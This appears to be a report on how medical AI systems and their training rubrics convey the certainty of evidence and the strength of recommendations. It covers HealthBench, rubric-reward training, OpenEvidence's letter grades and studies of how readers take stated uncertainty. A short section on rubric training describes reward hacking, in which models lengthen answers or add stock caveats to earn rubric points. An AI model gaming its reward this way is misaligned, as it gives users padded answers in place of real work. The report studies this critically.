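Without such criteria, an adjustment for length slightly penalizes the faithful answer, because the added words earn no points to offset the deduction. The published settings deduct about 0.3 points out of 100 on Professional and 0.8 on Hard for each extra 100 characters. Adding the sentence "This is a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence" would lower the score by roughly 0.2 points on Professional or 0.5 on Hard, which is trivial in a test.

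### Training on rubrics

A rubric can also serve as a training reward. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, write eight answers to each medical question. A judge model read each answer alongside the question's rubric and gave the answer one overall rating. Training then made the higher-rated answers in each group more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. As in training on pairwise preferences, a penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting version.

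The adjustment depends on an answer's advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the eight answers state a weak recommendation without its grade, the other four name the grade, and the answers are otherwise the same. If naming the grade raises the reward at all, the four that name it each get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1, however small the difference in reward. A criterion worth a few points could therefore have a strong effect, and if no criterion rewarded naming the grade, a small penalty for length could strongly discourage it. In practice, answers differ in many ways, which would often outweigh a small difference in reward, and a judge's single overall rating might not reflect a minor criterion at all.

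The training raised the model's score on HealthBench's English conversations from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Combining two judges and ignoring answers on which they strongly disagreed raised it to 0.364 and gave the best results on all seven themes, including uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini was both a judge in training and the grader in the test, but the ranking stayed similar when the researchers used a grader from another model family.

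Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring answers on which judges disagree could mean discarding cases where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses. On unsettled questions, judges might also disagree about an answer that reports a minority position, and the model would then learn nothing from it.

*Cura 1T* (2026) describes a much larger medical model, built on Kimi-K2.6, whose developers used rubrics to create training examples. The original model lost most of its points by leaving out required content, much as the chatbots in the cancer drug study left out weaknesses in the trials. After training, the score rose from 0.503 to 0.662 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.368 on HealthBench Hard. The developers discarded one early round because it made some answers much worse, even though it raised both overall scores.

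Gains like these partly reflect scoring that favors coverage. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria check that an answer includes something, and 22.5% check that it leaves something out. A longer answer has more chances to meet the first kind. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, training with one judge lengthened the average answer from 1,610 to 4,742 characters. With another judge, a length penalty kept answers near 1,800 characters without lowering the score. Physicians writing without AI scored only 0.13 on HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals, perhaps because they write short answers.

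Some researchers train models on HealthBench's rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the 5,000 conversations for training and the rest for evaluation. A high score after this training may mean the model has learned what this group of physicians tends to ask for. That would be good if the physicians asked for evidence grades, but the model could equally learn to add a standard caveat to every answer.

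### When the guideline changes

A rubric based on a current guideline can penalize an answer that later proves right. In August 2025, European guidelines supported paclitaxel-coated balloons for claudication, so a physician writing a rubric could reasonably have given points for recommending one. An answer recommending an uncoated balloon would have missed those points. By June 2026 the guideline panel had restricted the coated devices, and the same criterion would have rewarded outdated advice. A model trained on that criterion would keep recommending coated balloons until someone retrained it or gave it the new guideline.

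Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of HealthBench Professional's criteria on clinical facts or decisions were directly grounded in a guideline or similar document. They note that studies of real practice generally find that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of these departures are surely poor care, but some occur because the guideline doesn't fit the patient. Physicians may rely on official documents when they write criteria, even if they would treat some patients differently.

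The same paper gives an example about the certainty of evidence. Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, appeared to cure repeated pancreatitis in a woman who had a variant in the relevant gene but no diagnosis of cystic fibrosis. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question about her and checked the answers with Gemini, which they told to treat the drug's official label as the truth. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as correct, though the label covers only approved uses and was never meant to settle whether the drug works for others. When they also gave it the published case report, which is weak evidence for any answer because it describes only one patient, it chose "effective, with low certainty".

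A rubric shouldn't reward contradicting guidelines for its own sake, because most answers that do so are probably wrong. It would be better to score the reasoning along with the recommendation. For the claudication question, a rubric could have given points for mentioning the guideline's grade and the unpublished Swedish trial, which would have prepared the doctor for a change. Physicians can write such criteria without guessing which established practices will later be reversed.

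Testers can also revise rubrics. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) records the source document for each medical criterion, including the document's version and, where applicable, the certainty of the evidence. When a medical society updates a guideline, the testers can find every criterion that relied on the old version. But the approved documents are mostly guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks. A newly published trial, or an objection like the one to the paclitaxel update, might have no effect on the rubrics until it was incorporated into one of those documents.

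### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) does this with a proper scoring rule, as does the squared-error reward described earlier. Under such a rule, a model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. In *Rewarding Doubt*, a model that states a probability *p* receives a reward of ln(*p*) for a right answer and ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one.

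This can correct overconfidence, but only about what the answer key records. A model that correctly assigns high confidence to what ESGE advises doesn't score higher for adding that the evidence is low quality. When a question is unsettled, the key has no right answer to score against.

A developer could apply the same rule to the grade itself. The model would assign probabilities to high, moderate, low and very low certainty, and its reward would depend on the probability it gave to the panel's published rating. It would then learn to predict the panel's judgement, including any mistakes.

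### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This discourages bluffing, but the ranking is hard to apply to weak recommendations. "Inject adrenaline" could count as a confident right answer, while the version that mentions the weak grade could count as a hedged one and so rank lower. The ranking favours the more faithful version only if being right includes conveying how strong the recommendation is.

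The corresponding document for Anthropic's Claude models, a constitution published in January 2026, bears more directly on unsettled medical questions. It says Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude could therefore report a guideline's advice and add that the evidence looks weaker than the panel's wording implies. A rubric that gave points only for repeating the advice would not reward that caveat, and one that penalised departures from the guideline could train Claude to leave it out.

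## OpenEvidence's letter grade on each answer

A developer can grade the evidence separately and print the grade beside the answer, rather than rely on a model to choose the right wording. On 10 July 2026, OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that does this. In its announcement, OpenEvidence (2026) argues that AI systems gloss over differences in quality when they summarise several sources. It adds that formal graded reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions clinicians face, and that EvidenceGrade extends grading to many of the others.

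Daniel Nadler, the company's founder and chief executive, explained the procedure in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It screens out simple definition lookups and tasks such as summarising, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance, using a trained model that weighs the strength of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question.

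| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The strongest study designs that the question allows, such as randomised trials, sound systematic reviews, or good prospective cohorts and registries; a strong recommendation in an up-to-date, evidence-based guideline also counts |
| B (moderate) | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes, surrogate outcomes, some imprecision, or observational evidence for a treatment question |
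| C (limited) | Weaker designs, such as narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
| D (minimal) | Case reports, case series, preclinical data or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The software could not assign a grade |

TechTarget reports that OpenEvidence gives each paper a letter grade, while Fierce Healthcare describes a single final letter for the answer. Fierce Healthcare's account seems more likely to be right, because the outlet interviewed Nadler and reproduced the company's diagrams.

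The letters could reach a large share of American doctors. In July, 915,000 US clinicians with verified licences were using OpenEvidence, including more than 690,000 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that the service received over 42 million questions in September, though some would not have been suitable for grading. In December the company began offering US hospitals free integration with their electronic health records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

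### How the procedure differs from GRADE

A GRADE panel chooses which patients, treatments and outcomes to consider before it looks at the evidence, then rates the evidence for each outcome separately. A doctor's question to OpenEvidence may not mention any outcome, and the letter grade covers whatever the answer discusses.

A panel also ideally works from a systematic review, which uses a search that others can repeat. EvidenceGrade scores only the papers that the software retrieved, and these can vary. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, used the service's long-report feature to ask the same question about cervical screening on 15 April and 13 May 2026. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. The second list also went back a year further, so not all the added papers were new publications. They ran this comparison before OpenEvidence introduced letter grades,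 but it suggests that an answer's grade could change from one month to the next even if the evidence had not.

According to iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, OpenEvidence admits several such weaknesses in its account of building the feature. The software may miss relevant studies, especially negative ones. It may count several papers about the same patients as independent confirmation, or count a trial twice because an answer cites both the trial and a meta-analysis that includes it. iatroX sells a rival product, but it counts these admissions in OpenEvidence's favour.

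In the paclitaxel dispute, for example, software that treated the FDA's three trials and the 2018 meta-analysis as independent would probably have made the early warning about deaths look better confirmed than it was.

GRADE also lowers certainty for publication bias, which is even harder for software to detect because a literature search cannot find trials that were never published. Nadler's list of what the model weighs does not include publication bias.

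EvidenceGrade also seems to rate some observational research higher than GRADE, which starts such evidence at low certainty. EvidenceGrade defines B, or "moderate", to include observational evidence for a treatment question. The large French study of paclitaxel devices could therefore get a B, even though the apparent reduction in deaths probably arose because doctors chose healthier patients for the devices.

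Speed is the most obvious difference. *The Time Cost of Rigorous Methods* (GRADE Working Group, 2026) reports that one review team spent an average of 358 minutes per study assessing risk of bias in randomised trials, which is only one part of a GRADE rating. EvidenceGrade produces its letter in real time. That speed alone doesn't make the letter wrong, since software reads faster than people do. But a panel also argues about borderline judgements and publishes its reasons, which outsiders can then challenge.

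For most questions, the realistic alternative to EvidenceGrade is no grade, and a rough grade could well be better than none. Samuel Finlayson, who helped lead the work, calls the feature a complement to traditional evidence synthesis and "a starting point". Doctors might still give the letter more authority than that, partly because the name EvidenceGrade is so close to GRADE.

### How an A could hide low-certainty evidence

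The definition of an A mixes the certainty of the evidence with the strength of a recommendation, which GRADE keeps apart.

Blastomycosis, the fungal infection described earlier, is a good test case. The panel strongly recommended amphotericin over itraconazole, even though there was good evidence that amphotericin is more toxic and only low-certainty evidence that it might save more lives. If a doctor asked OpenEvidence which drug to give a patient with life-threatening blastomycosis, EvidenceGrade's definitions would support different letters for different parts of the answer. No one appears to have published the letter it gives this question.

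| What the software might grade | Letter the definitions would support |
|---|---|
| The guideline's strong recommendation, if the guideline counts as current | A |
| Evidence that amphotericin saves more lives | B or C, depending on the study designs |
| Evidence that amphotericin is more toxic | Probably A |

If the answer recommends amphotericin and carries an A, the doctor will probably assume that good studies show a survival benefit. For many patients this assumption would make no difference, because the panel's advice would be the same. But it matters if the patient already has failing kidneys, which amphotericin can damage further. The doctor then has to weigh a well-documented harm against a possible benefit, and needs to know that the benefit is uncertain. A doctor who knows this might call a specialist or discuss itraconazole with the patient, but an A gives them less reason to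 do either.

The software may handle this case better than its definitions suggest. It scores all the papers it retrieves, so weak survival studies could lower the grade even if the guideline's recommendation is strong. The published descriptions do not explain how it combines the scores.

The problem would be common if a strong recommendation were enough for an A, because most strong recommendations in the review of eight national guidelines were based on low- or very low-certainty evidence. A simple remedy would be to use the panel's rating of the evidence whenever a guideline publishes one and show the strength of the recommendation separately.

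A doctor could also make the opposite mistake and treat an A as an instruction to act. For example, a toxic cancer drug that clearly prolongs life could earn an A for its evidence but only a weak recommendation. The risk is greater because some other scales use an A for recommendations. An A from the US Preventive Services Task Force means that the panel recommends a service and is highly certain of a substantial net benefit, as the librarian Rachel Pinotti explains in a guide to evidence grades.

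### What a single letter leaves out

Many clinical answers combine claims with very different levels of support. An answer about paclitaxel-coated balloons might say that they reduce repeat procedures, that they did not improve quality of life at one year, and that they may increase deaths over five years. Randomised trials support the claim about repeat procedures well, but the claim about deaths is in dispute. If the answer got an A because of the trials on repeat procedures, a doctor might be just as confident in the claim about deaths. A lower grade would make the evidence on repeat procedures look weaker than it is.

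GRADE's overall rating has a similar limitation, but a GRADE panel also publishes a rating for each outcome, so a doctor can see which outcomes have weak evidence. EvidenceGrade could similarly attach a letter to each important claim.

Grading papers also can't show a disagreement between people who have read the same papers, such as the ESVS panel and its critics. Software could grade SWEDEPAD 2 accurately without showing a doctor that a group of specialists had objected to the guideline.

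The letter also would not show that a trial with pending results might soon change the advice. In August 2025, a month before the SWEDEPAD 2 results came out, even a fully accurate grade of the published papers on coated balloons would have been high. The text of an answer could mention the trial or the dissent, but a doctor would have to read it to find out.

The letter also applies to the evidence, not to the answer's wording. An answer that told a doctor "you should inject dilute adrenaline" before removing a large polyp could carry the same C as one that called the injection a weak suggestion. A careful reader would see from the C that something was wrong with the first answer, but not whether the panel had made a strong recommendation despite weak evidence or the software had overstated a weak recommendation.

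OpenEvidence (2026) defends this choice in a press release from 20 July, under the heading "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers". It argues that an answer's trustworthiness depends on the strength of the evidence behind it, and that having reviewers approve answers privately asks doctors to take the result on faith. The point about openness is reasonable, but an answer can still misreport strong evidence, so a doctor needs some check on both the evidence and the answer's account of it.

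### The AskTrip Answer Score

Trip Database, a medical search engine, rates the evidence and the answer separately in AskTrip, its question-answering service. When it introduced the idea, it described two scores from 1 to 3. The score for evidence strength depends on the type of study, consistency and directness, and is lower for trials, reviews and guidelines with weak methods. The score for answer quality depends on whether the answer addresses the question, uses the evidence faithfully and states its conclusions with suitable confidence.

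Trip Database gives the example of a question about whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The software found almost no direct evidence, and the closest article covered a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so evidence strength scored 1. The answer still scored 3 for quality because it explained the chemical difference correctly and stated that no direct comparison existed. By contrast, an inflated answer about polyps should lose marks for quality even if it named the right procedure.

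Trip Database planned to release the score in early May 2026, and it was in use by September. By then, a problem with its design had emerged. According to Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026), the display included a colour-coded overall score, which could look reassuring even when the evidence was limited. Trip Database removed the overall score and now shows only the two separate ratings, for "evidence base" and "answer quality".

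The two scores were separate from the start, but combining them into one colour brought back the confusion that separating them was meant to prevent. The current display still has no rating for expert dissent or open trials. The post that introduced the score also gives no figures on how often its ratings match those of human experts, so although the score is better designed, it may not be more accurate than OpenEvidence's letters.

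### Independent evaluations

Researchers have tested OpenEvidence's answers and references, but no published study appears to have tested its letter grades. iatroX's *Does Explaining Evidence Help Doctors Learn?* also reports that no public evaluation shows how closely the grades match expert appraisal.

The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* covers 11 studies from a search that ended in January 2026, six months before EvidenceGrade launched. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that guidelines cover, and its accuracy varied on complex cases. It avoided fabricating citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. A grade for the cited papers would not reveal that error, and a high grade could make the error more convincing.

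*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations in the service's responses to 150 prompts. It confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. General chatbots did much worse in the BMJ Open audit. But the study did not test whether the references supported the answers' clinical claims, which a doctor relying on a grade would need to know.

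Comparisons of OpenEvidence with general models are contested. A study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against three general models, according to Exame. It used 500 questions on medical knowledge, 500 items on agreement with clinical criteria, and 100 real questions from doctors. Twelve clinicians reviewed the answers to the doctors' questions. The general models did better on all three sets. OpenEvidence replied that the benchmarks were unsuitable for judging clinical tools and accused the researchers of a conflict of interest, TechTarget reports. In September, a letter in the same journal also questioned how broadly the study's conclusions apply.

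A later preprint from a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco found the opposite, with physicians scoring OpenEvidence highest on every measure. According to TechTarget, citing STAT, the company had approached the researcher, supplied the data, paid the survey respondents and helped plan the data collection, without disclosing its involvement. The result is therefore not independent evidence, though it could be right.

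OpenEvidence's July press release instead emphasises which tools doctors choose. In a trial of 101 US physicians, one group could use any resource while working through clinical cases. That group used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI chatbots for 19.8%. More than half of the responses involved neither. The figures are evidence that OpenEvidence is popular among doctors who use AI, but popularity is a poor guide to whether its grades are accurate, since few doctors have time to check them.

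The company's newer models may also behave differently from those in the published studies. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September the company's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA. MedQA consists of multiple-choice exam questions, each with a single correct answer, so a perfect score is a weak indication of how well a model grades uncertain evidence.

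Testing the letters directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask the software questions from systematic reviews that are not yet published, so that it could not copy their GRADE ratings, and then compare its letters with those ratings. They would need to include strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence, and to ask each question several times to see whether the letter changed. Comparing the letters with the ratings for individual outcomes would also show how often one letter concealed a large difference between outcomes.

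### The US rule on reviewable recommendations

American law gives developers a reason to show the evidence behind their software's advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must make its recommendations to health professionals. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing a patient or choosing a treatment.

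In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how their software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how they validated it. Citations help with this because doctors can open the papers. But OpenEvidence returned an average of 33 references per prompt in the study by Lotan and colleagues, and few doctors could read that many between patients.

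A letter grade saves the doctor time, but it is also a judgement. To review an A, the doctor would need to know which papers counted most and whether the grade came from trials or from a guideline's strong recommendation. If the software showed only the letter, the doctor could rely on it instead of examining the evidence. The fourth condition is supposed to prevent that kind of reliance.

In its revised guidance, the FDA also relaxes its earlier position on software that offers a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce its device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A weak recommendation usually means more than one option is reasonable, so software that presented it as the only choice might fall outside this allowance. Adding a grade of C to the answer would not show the doctor what the other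 options were.

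## How clinicians and patients respond to stated uncertainty

A letter grade such as EvidenceGrade's can help only if readers understand it and take it into account. Researchers have mostly tested this with guideline summaries and public-health messages, and less often with AI answers. In these tests, clinicians wanted a recommendation and often misunderstood something about the evidence. Members of the public who saw no quality rating reacted much as if the evidence were good.

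### Clinicians in ten countries

Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018), in *Do clinicians want recommendations*, tested how clinicians respond to weak evidence with and without a guideline panel's recommendation. They surveyed attendees at medical meetings in ten countries, and 496 of 687 completed the survey. Most respondents worked in internal or family medicine, and just over half were still in training.

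Each clinician received two scenarios based on real guideline questions for which the evidence was of low or very low certainty. Clinicians were randomly assigned either two scenarios involving strong recommendations or two involving weak ones. One scenario came with a table of the evidence and the panel's recommendation, including its strength and the certainty of the evidence. The other came with a table and a written summary of the same evidence, but no recommendation.

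Among clinicians who answered the preference question, 86% of those given strong recommendations and 81% of those given weak ones preferred a recommendation alongside the evidence. Four multiple-choice questions then tested whether clinicians understood the risk without treatment, the difference treatment made, the confidence interval and the certainty of the evidence. The researchers also asked clinicians given strong recommendations what they would do.

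| Question | Panel's advice | All four answers right, with / without recommendation | Would follow the panel, with / without recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, for avian influenza | Strong | 39% / 39% | 79% / 54% |
| Long-term aspirin for people prone to clots but without symptoms | Strong, against | 25% / 32% | 91% / 85% |
| More potassium in the diet | Weak | 40% / 43% | Not analysed |
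| Compression stockings for long-distance travellers at increased risk of clots | Weak | 44% / 57% | Not analysed |

Seeing a recommendation did not improve understanding, and seems to have reduced it for the stockings (relative risk 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.99). Clinicians who had the panel's answer may have read the table less carefully. But the group without the recommendation also had the written summary, which could explain their better scores. The paper reports only how many people got all four questions right, so it doesn't show how many understood the certainty rating.

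The recommendation affected what clinicians said they would do. Of those who saw only the evidence on oseltamivir, 84% thought its benefits outweighed its harms, but only 54% would have recommended it. Of those who also saw the recommendation, 79% would have. The effect on aspirin was much smaller, a gap between 91% and 85%. By a rough calculation, that gap could easily be chance, although the difference was significant when the researchers compared answers on the full four-point scale from "yes" to "no".

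Neumann and colleagues say these changes made the intended action more appropriate, meaning closer to the panel's advice. Several of the researchers belonged to the GRADE working group and had written guidelines. With evidence this uncertain, the panel could be wrong, and a recommendation would then have moved clinicians toward the wrong action.

The researchers did not analyse intended action for the weak recommendations because more than one choice was reasonable. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the word "weak" made clinicians more willing to choose differently.

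The results suggest that when an AI answer gives both a grade and a directive, the directive will influence many doctors more than the grade. If an answer read "you should inject dilute adrenaline" beside a grade of C, doctors might still give the injection in nearly every case. The directive's wording therefore needs to be as tentative as the recommendation, whatever the grade beside it. This is an extrapolation, because the trial added recommendations to evidence, whereas a test of graded AI answers would add the grade to a recommendation.

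### Ranges, vague sentences and quality labels

Organisations sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first experiment, some participants read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The remaining participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures.

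The researchers measured the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number fell less, by 0.03 with the range and 0.21 with the vague sentence.

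However, the range implied that the unemployment figure was off by at most about 5%, while the sentence set no limit, so readers could reasonably have imagined a much larger error. Putting the word "estimated" before a figure did not make it seem any less certain.

The results for ranges were similar outside the laboratory. In a field experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw a range around the 3.9% rate thought the figure was slightly less certain than other readers did (*d* = 0.19), but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied 10,519 people and found that a range might slightly reduce trust in a COVID-19 statistic but not in its source.

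Numerical ranges do not suit every patient. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups about breast screening in which a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust in the information. More-educated women generally wanted patients to see the interval.

Psychologists distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about the estimate itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the studies behind it. A confidence interval conveys direct uncertainty, while a GRADE rating such as "low quality" conveys indirect uncertainty.

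Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested ratings of evidence quality in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* by showing 2,140 US adults an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19. In the second of two experiments, the infographic described the evidence as high quality or low quality, or did not mention quality. Trust in the information averaged 4.68 on a seven-point scale with the "high" label, 4.07 with the "low" label and 4.48 with no label.

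The "high" label made no significant difference compared with no label, so the researchers conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as high quality. That conclusion may go slightly too far, since the unlabelled group's average was about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". But the result suggests that an AI answer can make evidence seem more certain than it is just by leaving out a low rating, even if the answer's wording is neutral.

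The "low" label also made people think eye protection worked less well (*d* = 0.19 compared with no label). Its effect on behaviour is less clear. In the first experiment, people who saw "low" said they were less likely to wear eye protection than people who saw "high", but the difference was not significant in the second.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) ran a separate series of three studies with 6,489 UK residents, reported in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. They attached quality labels to the estimated death rate among people who tested positive for COVID-19, and also tried a label stating that the quality "could be high or could be low". The table compares the effects of each message with those of giving no information about uncertainty.

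| Message | Change in trust in the information (*d*) | Change in trust in the source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| "Could be somewhat higher or lower" | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| "Low" quality, eye protection | −0.25 | – |
| "Low" quality, COVID-19 death rate | −0.31 | – |
| Quality "could be high or could be low" | −0.36 in one study, −0.22 (not significant) in another | – |

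A range and a quality label could affect trust differently because a range keeps the central estimate and shows how far off it is likely to be. A "low quality" label casts doubt on the methods behind the estimate, and on any range around it, without indicating how large the error might be. The vague sentence about unemployment also didn't indicate the size of the error, and it reduced trust more than any label, so vagueness may matter as much as the kind of uncertainty. These comparisons are rough because the messages covered different topics and the participants came from different countries.

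People reacted to the uncertain rating about as strongly as to a low one, so they might read EvidenceGrade's U as a bad grade, although it means the software could not assign one.

Disagreement among experts had a similar effect. In the first of the 2022 studies, telling people that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed reduced trust by 0.24, and citing a lack of data instead reduced it by 0.28. In the third study, adding either reason to a "low" label made no significant difference compared with the label alone. Readers of an AI answer about paclitaxel devices might therefore trust the evidence less if the answer mentions the dispute, even if the objection is weak.

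Lower trust is appropriate when the evidence is weak. The danger is that readers also lose trust in the adviser, though the experiments with ranges suggest that this loss is very small. The main measures in the studies of quality labels covered trust in the information but not in whoever issued it.

### Hedged answers from AI systems

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how people use an AI answer. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I am sure it's". People also relied on 84% of answers that began "It's most likely", so readers might miss the doubt in GRADE's "probably". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase was probably judged only about 25 times, and small differences between phrases mean little.

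In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a larger, pre-registered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. When the AI expressed uncertainty, particularly in the first person, people trusted it less, followed its wrong answers less often and answered more questions correctly. The improvement in accuracy makes this the most encouraging result for hedging.

People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, describes two problems that the study identified. The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think they know. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well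 models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations made the overestimation worse, while wording that matched the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. The effect of length could be a problem for graded answers, because a sentence about weak evidence might lower a reader's confidence, but the added length could raise it again. A short grade would reduce this risk.

A more recent experiment on fact-checking found a smaller effect. *Show me the evidence* (2026) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both appear to describe it. The researchers gave 208 people AI verdicts on factual claims along with two evidence documents. Some also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, others saw an explanation of its verdict, and the rest saw neither.

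| Explanation | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Explaining the uncertainty reduced reliance on incorrect advice by about 3 percentage points compared with giving no explanation. Judging from the percentages, each group made around 280 decisions, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Explaining the verdict seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, but that could also be due to chance.

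Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened either. People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less. A doctor who had come to trust a clinical AI might likewise stop checking its sources, though a busy doctor has less time to read than a study participant.

All of these experiments concerned uncertainty about whether the AI was right. A doctor who reads that ESGE makes only a weak recommendation for adrenaline should trust that this is ESGE's position and still feel free to decide against the injection. Beginning the same answer with "I'm not sure, but" would make the doctor doubt whether ESGE advises this at all. That first-person hedges worked is therefore only indirect evidence that stating the grade of a recommendation would work.

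### The case for a plain answer

A doctor between patients may want one clear instruction. Some would argue that an AI should give it without caveats, because doctors will ignore them or waste time on them. Training on the choices of raters who mildly prefer plain answers would also push models toward omitting caveats.

The ten-country trial gives this argument some support. Most clinicians wanted a recommendation, and many misunderstood part of the evidence even when shown a table. Without a recommendation, nearly half would not have given oseltamivir to someone with avian influenza, although most of them thought it would do more good than harm. The trial did not measure how long decisions took, but that hesitation could harm patients in a real emergency.

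Doctors working alone also make mistakes that a clear answer might prevent. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%) about written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. But the researchers had chosen complex cases on which their AI model also did poorly, and a clear answer would help in such cases only when it was right. They randomly assigned the physicians to three forms of AI advice, partly to learn whether giving them more room for their own reasoning would reduce over-reliance on bad advice.

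The better reply to the objection is that the right treatment can depend on a patient's values. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that informed patients who would go against a weak recommendation typically have different values and preferences from those who would follow it. A plain answer does little harm when the recommendation is strong, because almost all informed patients would accept it. When the recommendation is weak, a plain answer leads some patients to a treatment that is wrong for them, even if the AI has the medical facts right.

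Suppose 95 of every 100 informed patients would accept a strongly recommended treatment, and 70 of every 100 would accept a weakly recommended one. If doctors gave the treatment to everyone, 5 patients in the first group and 30 in the second would get something they would have turned down. A note that the recommendation is weak could help even if it persuaded only half the doctors to ask patients what they prefer, because about 15 of those 30 patients could then get the option they wanted. Asking equally often about the strongly recommended treatment would help only two or three patients.

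The strength of a recommendation matters more than the certainty of the evidence when a doctor is deciding whether to ask what the patient wants. A toxic cancer drug that clearly prolongs life would get a high letter grade for evidence, and that grade would give the doctor no reason to ask. A short answer could give one: "The panel makes only a weak recommendation for this drug. It prolongs life but has serious side effects, so it's worth asking the patient which matters more."

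This reply does not apply to every weak recommendation. Few patients would have a view on whether the endoscopist should inject adrenaline into the stalk of a polyp. That recommendation rests on low-quality evidence, and the grade is mainly useful to the endoscopist, who might have a reason to do something else. A doctor in a hurry could reasonably skip reading the grade. Even then, "ESGE suggests" takes no longer to read than "you should", so the firmer wording has little benefit.

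People who want a plain answer may still want it graded. The recommendations that clinicians preferred in the ten-country trial were labelled with their strength and the certainty of the evidence. An AI answer could do the same by opening with the recommendation in the panel's own verb, giving the grade in the next sentence and leaving the details for those who want them.

### What researchers have measured

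Most of these studies measured what people understood, believed or said they would do. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) measured decisions in real consultations, using a month-long randomised trial that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. When patients had access to a chatbot whose advice leaned away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, decisions in their consultations shifted in the same directions. The trial is good evidence that AI advice can change real care, even when it reaches the doctor through the patient. It did not test whether adding an evidence grade changes the effect of that advice.

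| Outcome | Measured so far | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Clinicians' understanding of evidence summaries | Whether readers of an AI answer know what its grade means |
| Trust | The public's reactions to ranges and quality labels | Clinicians' and patients' trust in AI answers with grades |
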